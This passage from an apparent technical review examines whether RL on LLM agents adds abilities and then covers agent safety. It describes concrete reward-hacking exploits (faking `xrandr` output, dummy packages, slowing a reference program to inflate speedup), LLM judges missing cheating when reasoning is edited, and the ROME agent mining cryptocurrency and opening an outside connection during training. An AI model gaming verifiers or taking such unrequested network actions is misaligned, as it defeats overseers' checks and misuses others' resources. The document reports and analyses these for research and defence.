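Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its maker had already post-trained, on the same 200 questions. They trained one with SFT on a single demonstration per question, built from a template and the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. They trained the other with 1,000 steps of GRPO, with eight attempts per question and a reward for an exactly correct answer. Both could search a small collection of paragraphs.

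The researchers then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems, 100 of each kind. Comparison questions need two independent searches. Bridge questions, like the one about the director, need a second search that depends on the result of the first. The models could make up to five searches per attempt on both kinds of question. They attempted the mathematics problems without tools, as a control. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

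| Problems | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained and lost by SFT | Gained and lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | +5, −0 | +3, −3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | +5, −2 | +5, −1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | +3, −7 | +5, −1 |

On bridge questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), matched it at around four attempts, and was four points ahead at 64. If RL had only sharpened existing skills, the RL model would have led on a single attempt and fallen behind with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL with tools expands what an agent can do on tasks that require one search to build on another, and that SFT on the same questions reduces it.

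### Testing the claim of new abilities

The numbers are too small for that conclusion. Six bridge questions changed hands between the starting model and the RL model. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would have occurred with probability

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22.$$

This two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.22, which is quite compatible with chance. The same test gives 0.34 for the 3-to-7 split between SFT and the starting model.

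The difference between RL and SFT is better supported. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model didn't. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02. Some caution is still needed, because this is the most uneven of several splits in the paper.

RL's gain was also no larger on bridge questions than on comparison questions. The model gained five questions and lost one in each set. Combining the sets gives 10 gained and 2 lost, with a probability of about 0.04, which is some evidence that RL widened the range of search questions the model could answer. But it doesn't support the claim that the effect is specific to searches that depend on each other.

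Many of the bridge questions may not have needed two searches. With a single search, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 at least once. It may have found enough in one paragraph, or it may have remembered or guessed the missing fact.

Failing a problem in all 64 attempts also doesn't show that a model can't solve it. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of failing every attempt. The problem is almost as likely to appear solved as unsolved, so its status can change between two tests of the same model. The mathematics control shows how often this might happen, since the status of six problems differed between the models there although the RL model was no better overall. Zhai and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by simulating new attempts at each model's observed success rates. But a problem with no successes in 64 attempts has an observed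 rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulation, and the method can't detect this error.

The results also come from one RL run. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model.

SFT and RL used the same questions, but SFT had one templated demonstration per question, while RL trained on about 16,000 attempts. This weakens Zhai and colleagues' argument that only the learning signal can explain the difference between the two models. As described earlier, demonstrations that don't come from real attempts can be much poorer teaching material, so the drop after SFT may be due more to the template than to imitation in general. The researchers also trained each model separately from the same start, so they did not test SFT followed by RL, the recipe most developers use.

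### What changed inside the attempts

Zhai and colleagues also counted how many different sequences of search queries each model used over 64 attempts at a bridge question. The starting model averaged 40, the RL model 46 and the SFT model 15. This is their clearest finding about how RL changed the agent, and it fits the coverage results, because a model that keeps trying the same searches gains little from extra attempts.

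They then measured how well the starting model predicted the RL model's successful attempts, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between. Perplexity was 2.1 for search queries and 3.1 for the reasoning around them, and the researchers infer that RL mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds. But reasoning may be harder to predict than a query that repeats names from the question. The ratio is almost the same for the SFT model's attempts (2.7 to 3.9), which suggests that the gap reflects the kind of text more than the effect of RL.

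In a third test, one model wrote the answer using the other model's search results. All four combinations scored between 13% and 15%, a difference of only one or two questions, so the test can't show whether better searching or better reasoning mattered more.

The five bridge questions that only the RL model solved are more informative, though they are just examples. The starting model usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its original question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The RL model copied the name it needed into the next query.

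Zhai and colleagues describe all this as reweighting, in which RL favours some of the model's existing strategies without adding many new ones. That sounds much closer to sharpening than their headline claim does. The description and the claim can be compatible in a task with many steps, because a model can often get each step right and still almost never complete the whole task. In the 20-step task described earlier, raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 90% would raise the rate for the whole task from about one in a million to 12%.

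### Longer tasks and larger numbers of attempts

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this account on four kinds of task. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded at least once in eight attempts before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

| Task | Quarter of the turns | All the turns |
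|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming over several rounds) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (querying databases) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

RL helped only when the agent had enough turns. Zhu and colleagues then put both models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The RL model chose the better action in 43% of cases on FrozenLake and 47% on DeepCoder-MT. After the researchers planted an error, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases on both. It also finished the task more often than the other model after the error, 51% of the time against 39% on FrozenLake and 39% against 23% on DeepCoder-MT.

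This is the kind of planted-error test recommended in the previous section, and it is the best evidence here that RL can improve self-correction itself. It also suggests why a short turn limit hides the benefit, since an agent with no turns left can't repair anything. Varying the limit during training reduced the problem. When limited to a quarter of the turns, models trained this way succeeded about 7.5 points more often than those trained with the full limit throughout, and they did no worse with all the turns.

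The RL models in this study stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite with up to 128 attempts. Its results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on FrozenLake and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and are averaged over five runs of each method.

| Task | Model | One attempt | At least one success in 128 |
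|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Starting model | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| FrozenLake | GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| FrozenLake | GRPO with adjusted temperature | 67.3 | 81.2 |
| Sokoban | Starting model | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| Sokoban | GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| Sokoban | GRPO with adjusted temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 |

Interaction over many turns therefore does not guarantee expansion. The adjusted version samples hard tasks at a higher temperature during training, so that the model tries more varied approaches, and easy tasks at a lower temperature. It recovered most of the lost coverage on Sokoban, which suggests that some of the loss comes from the training method and is avoidable. The disagreement over FrozenLake is harder to resolve because the two studies used different starting models and training settings.

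Oh and colleagues compared 14 publicly released base models with the versions their makers had post-trained. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B never solved in 128 attempts from 12% to 44%, but it also raised the share the model always solved from zero to 26%. These comparisons cover everything the makers did after pretraining, including SFT, so they can't show what RL did alone.

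The harness also affects this judgment. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple prompt and parsed their tool calls more leniently. On BFCL, this raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts from 15% to 49%, averaged across eight base models. With the standard harness, much of the gain from post-training would have looked like new ability, even though the base models mainly needed help with the format.

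Coverage and accuracy can rise together. When Yu and colleagues trained their SFT checkpoints to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, their looser GRPO recipes raised both average accuracy and pass@32 by more than ten points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Their baseline, which had a tighter clip and a KL penalty, showed the usual trade-off, gaining accuracy but losing coverage. They attribute the joint improvement to the outside information that tools provide, but the baseline had the same tools, so tools alone can't explain it.

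The choice of baseline also matters. Yu and colleagues measured the gain from RL relative to the SFT checkpoints. Their 4B checkpoint solved AIME problems less often with tools than the original 4B model did without them, so part of its rise in pass@32 could be the recovery of an ability that SFT had disrupted. This doesn't apply to their 7B checkpoint, which did better with tools than the original 7B model did without them. The pass@3 gains on ClawEval in the previous section are also inconclusive, because three attempts are too few to tell whether RL taught the skill or only surfaced it.

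### How much comes from earlier training

According to Lambert's "elicitation theory," pretraining determines most of a model's potential, and post-training brings it out. To test this, researchers have to change the earlier training and then apply the same RL, but they can rarely do this with a released model whose training data is secret.

Bansal and colleagues trained their own models, so they could run RL from early pretraining checkpoints. RL began to work surprisingly early, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, when it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. But some runs from the early checkpoints didn't improve at all, so success at that point depended partly on luck.

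On harder competition problems, direct RL on the 1B model was less effective. A model four times as large scored higher before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original 50 billion made the gain from RL much larger. The extra text also made pretraining a fifth longer, but the larger model was trained with far more computing power without the same benefit, so the content of the text is more likely the cause than the longer training.

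*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a fully controlled setting. It finds that a model needs at least a small amount of exposure to a rare context during pretraining before it can generalize to that context. It also tests mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective data. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

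Both studies concern reasoning without tools. The closest evidence for agents is the AliceAI comparison described earlier, in which a model pretrained on examples of agentic work performed better after the same SFT and RL. Together these results are good evidence that earlier training strongly affects what RL can achieve, but they don't show that the finished behaviour was already present before RL. A model can need pretraining on mathematics to learn a skill through RL without having learned that skill in pretraining, just as a student needs algebra before learning calculus.

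Earlier training also doesn't completely fix the result, since demonstrations can widen or narrow a model's range. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem gave better pass@32 than RL, while SFT on a single solution did about as well as RL. In the search experiment, training on one templated demonstration per question left the model with far fewer kinds of search. A developer who wants to widen an agent's range through SFT should probably collect several different successful attempts at each task.

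### What "eliciting" can fairly mean

With no limit on attempts, almost any model can solve almost any task. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A claim that a model "could already" do something therefore has to come with a stated number of attempts, turn limit and harness. The table uses 300 attempts because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time.

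| Before training, in 300 attempts | After training, in 300 attempts | Fair description |
|---|---|---|
| Some successes | Succeeds most of the time | Training made an existing ability reliable. |
| No successes | Succeeds regularly | The ability is new at this budget. |
| No successes | One or two successes | There is no clear change. |
| Regular successes | No successes | Training narrowed the model's range. |

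In this sense, "eliciting agency" means using limited further training to make planning, tool use and self-correction dependable in a model that already has most of the parts. The starting model doesn't need to contain a complete agent. The 20-step example would count as new at any realistic budget, even though RL only made familiar actions more likely.

For many developers, whether reinforcement learning taught the skill or only surfaced it matters less than how they plan to use the model. An agent that gets one attempt at a customer's request benefits from sharpening, even if its range narrows. If a program can check each result and the budget allows a hundred attempts, as in a search for a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm, the starting model or the SFT checkpoint may be the better choice.

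To find out what RL added, a developer should compare four models: the starting model, one with SFT alone, one with RL alone, and one with both. If the model with both has a skill that the SFT-only model also has but the starting model lacks, the skill came from the demonstrations, and RL at most made it reliable.

Only tasks that the starting model fails in all of its first 64 attempts or so need the full 300. The starting model should get a fresh set of attempts at those tasks alongside the trained agent, because some of its failures will have been bad luck. If it then solves about as many as the trained agent, the apparent new abilities were noise.

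## Checking a trained agent for cheating and unsafe behaviour

The comparisons so far are based on assuming that an agent that passes a task has really done it. But if the verifier accepts wrong work, RL can teach the agent to produce it, a problem called reward hacking. An agent can also solve a task honestly but do something harmful along the way, or carry out a request it should have refused. Developers can't detect these problems from benchmark scores, so they have to test for them separately.

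### How a weak verifier teaches cheating

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from SETA, an open collection of command-line environments. The agent must set up a virtual display on a server so that browser tests can take screenshots at three resolutions. When the display works, the standard command `xrandr` lists all three resolutions.

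Agents found three ways to pass without setting up a display. They replaced `xrandr` with a script that prints the three expected lines, installed empty packages with the right names, or ran a dummy process that looks like a display server. The server still couldn't take a screenshot, but the attempt got full marks.

Suppose one of eight attempts at this task swaps the command and passes, while the other seven try honestly and fail. With the GRPO advantages given earlier, the cheating attempt gets +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, so training pushes the model towards cheating and away from honest work. If six of the honest attempts had also passed, the cheating attempt would have got only +0.38, the same as each of them. Weak verifiers therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where cheating may be the only thing that earns a reward.

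### How many open tasks reward cheating

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, searched five public collections for tasks like this. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the tasks with an added instruction to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts yielded 395 suspect tasks, and further attempts confirmed that 331 of them were exploitable.

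| Collection | Tasks | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |
| Original Terminal-Bench | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |

Some collections share tasks. Counting each task once, 331 of 1,860 (about 18%) were exploitable. Zhong and colleagues, the same six researchers, give a count of 323. They checked 49 of the environments by hand and found no false alarms.

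These figures probably understate how many tasks an agent could exploit, because a verifier can have a flaw that the search missed. Yao and colleagues audited the original TMax tasks and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them, but some of the faults were not weak verifiers, and the audit did not require a working exploit to count a fault.

The figures also don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted, because the researchers told the models to cheat. Even with that instruction, 48% of Claude's passing attempts were honest solutions, compared with 2% of Gemini's. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated without being told to in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That is one closed model on one benchmark, so the rate for an open-weight agent could be very different.

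Most of the exploits were simple. About 62% of the cheating attempts included code that passed the tests but did no real work, and 29% included made-up output. About 15% involved reading the verifier or the answers, and 12% involved replacing system programs or libraries. An attempt could fall into several categories.

A developer can measure cheating in a trained agent by planting opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adapts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to give the agent a chance to find a hidden solution or read the tests. Because the researchers know where these opportunities are, they can reliably detect when the agent takes one. The method misses any other form of cheating, so an agent with a low measured rate may still cheat in other ways.

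### What repairing verifiers can and can't do

Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that repairs verifiers automatically. One model, the hacker, looks for a way to cheat. Another, the fixer, changes the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the program reaches its limit.

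Gemini 3 Flash had hacked and repaired the verifiers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tested the repaired verifiers. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded before and after the repairs. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics chips.

| Attack | KernelBench | Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a published exploit | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |

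Repairs worked much better on KernelBench, probably because all its tasks share one verifier. A fix found on one task protects the rest, and the researchers needed to test only one. Most terminal tasks have their own tests, with their own gaps. In the display example, checking that `xrandr` is genuine would still leave the other two exploits open.

Repairs can also reject good work. On KernelBench, the program used a single reference solution in place of a solver model, and a fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference didn't use. A developer should therefore test each repair on several different honest solutions.

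Some exploits are hard to anticipate. KernelBench rewards speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the agent's. One hacker that could read the verifier obtained a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times by slowing down the reference program. This trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts without access to the verifier. Fixing the verifier doesn't undo what a model has already learned, so a developer who finds widespread cheating may need to return to an earlier checkpoint.

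A language model can look for cheating that the verifier missed. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score attempts for suspicious behaviour, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts.

| What the judge could read | Cheating attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, tool calls and results | 82% |
| The same, with mentions of cheating edited out of the reasoning | 62% |
| Tool calls and results only | 44% |

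If 50 of 1,000 attempts involved cheating, the judge would catch about 41 of them with the full record and 22 without the reasoning. In both cases it would also flag about 48 honest attempts. It is therefore more useful for choosing which attempts a person should read than for setting rewards automatically. The judge would catch fewer cheating attempts if the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

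### What the ROME agent did during training

Even a perfect verifier would miss harmful actions that don't affect the result. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the best-known example, which involved ROME, an open agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team built on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model and trained with SFT and RL.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its RL records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs recorded the agent starting the tool calls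 that led to the traffic.

The team reports that during RL the agent used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address, which can bypass protections against incoming traffic. Neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. The team doesn't say how many incidents there were or identify the checkpoint and tasks involved, so we can't tell from its report how common the behaviour was.

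It is much less clear why the agent took these actions. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of RL, which suggests they were a means to some other end, but it doesn't show how mining would have raised the agent's score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent was pursuing a high score, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says it "went rogue". Both claims go further than the evidence in the team's account.

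A commenter in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would have been very useful to an attacker but of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud. The logs as described don't rule this out, because installing a package is also a tool call that the agent starts.

In response, the team created training tasks with hazards hidden in instructions, code repositories and tools. A coding task might, for instance, tempt the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced safe trajectories for use in SFT and RL. Axios and Live Science report that the team also tightened the agent's restrictions. In its own account of its response, the team describes only the new data and doesn't say whether the incidents stopped.

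The first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves. A developer should therefore block outgoing connections by default and allow only those the tasks need. This protects the network whether the agent chooses to open a connection or a malicious package does. The developer should also record each blocked request, with the task attempt that made it, somewhere the agent can't change the records.

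### Harmless demonstrations can weaken refusals

Companies usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse such requests after SFT on harmless agent tasks. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on web navigation, then gave them harmful web tasks from their own benchmark, WebDojo.

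| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. GLM and Qwen rarely refused before training, so their higher completion rates must come mainly from greater skill. That is still a safety problem, but teaching a model to refuse is a different task from preserving its existing refusals.

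Refusals fell more consistently after SFT on harmless coding tasks. On RedCode-Exec, a test of harmful coding requests, the refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6% for Llama, from 13.7% to 1.5% for GLM and from 6.0% to 3.1% for Qwen. Refusals also fell for the closed models, from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o mini.

The first few words of a response seem to strongly affect whether the model refuses. Before training, every refusal by Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After SFT on demonstrations of completed tasks, the model became much more likely to open by starting the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task on WebDojo, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

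The proposed remedy, PING, searches for a better opening. A language model suggests candidates, and the program keeps the one with the best combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. Average refusal rates rose by 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks, apparently in percentage points, while performance on harmless tasks fell by 1.8%.

### Whether SFT and RL differ

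*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code, without tools. On average, SFT raised the rate of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points, while RL with automatically checked answers lowered it by about three.

Some of the harm from RL does not show up in the average. The table shows results on the largest of the five tests, which has 1,000 harmful prompts, for models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

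| Further training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% |

RL's increase of 5.8 points is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. SFT still did much more damage, but the three trained models learned from different data, which could explain part of the gap. Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that RL preserves safety, but it assumes a reward unrelated to safety and a KL penalty, which many agent projects drop.

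RL on agent tasks can make a model less safe in ways that ordinary tests miss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models to answer harmless questions with a search engine. Given harmful requests in the usual way, the trained models refused about as strongly as before. But when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, their search queries were up to about 69% less safe than those of the original models.

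The likely reason is that RL rewarded queries that closely matched the question, since these helped find the answer. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful search. The Llama model sometimes made such searches even without the special prompt, although its refusal score stayed high. A developer therefore needs to check the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer.

Yang and colleagues reduced harmful searches by adding a penalty during RL. They found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with these searches, then lowered the reward when a query shifted the activity in that direction. This restored the original level of search safety within 200 training steps, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

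There is also evidence that safety can survive later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models to act more carefully, for example by checking which files matter before deleting any. He then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gain remained. Both stages used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts, so the result may not apply to SFT or to RL on new attempts. The models also had little safety to lose before he trained them, since they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

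SFT on successful demonstrations therefore looks like a greater threat to refusals than RL, but none of these studies compares the two on the same agent tasks, starting from the same model. Until one does, a developer should test for harmful behaviour after each stage.

Adding safety examples to the SFT data is the most direct remedy. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on harmless tool use and filtered safety examples. The model's refusal rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, rose from 28.4% to 75.0%. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), similar training raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate on AgentHarm from 60.8% to 100% but made the model worse at ordinary work.

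Training the model to make an explicit safety check before acting may reduce the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful AgentHarm tasks with such checks and 59% without them. It also did better on harmless tasks with the checks.

### What changes once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can remove these protections by leaving out PING's opening words or by repeating SFT and RL with harmful tasks. Plaut cites several studies in which a few hostile examples were enough to undo a chat model's safety training. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. After an open release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have.

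A developer therefore has to estimate how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss, by trying to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used RL with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which an agent breaks into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

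Even after this training, gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. gpt-oss may have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

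This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, but it gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, because an attacker might have better data and training methods will improve while the weights remain available. An RL run like the one behind TMax-9B takes only days, so later misuse may not require a large company's resources.

The case for open release is still strong. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally and to test ways of making it safer. The internal analysis in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how agents decide whether to use a tool on a harmful request, required the weights, as did the search penalty from Yang and colleagues. Most of the SFT and RL experiments covered here also depended on models that anyone could download and train.

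Closed weights alone don't make a model safe either. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made a tool call in response to 21% to 44% of harmful requests. Hahm and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals in closed models too.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives researchers and small developers of a useful tool. But a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk. A developer should therefore compare the worst-case version with both a fixed danger threshold and the best open-weight model already available.
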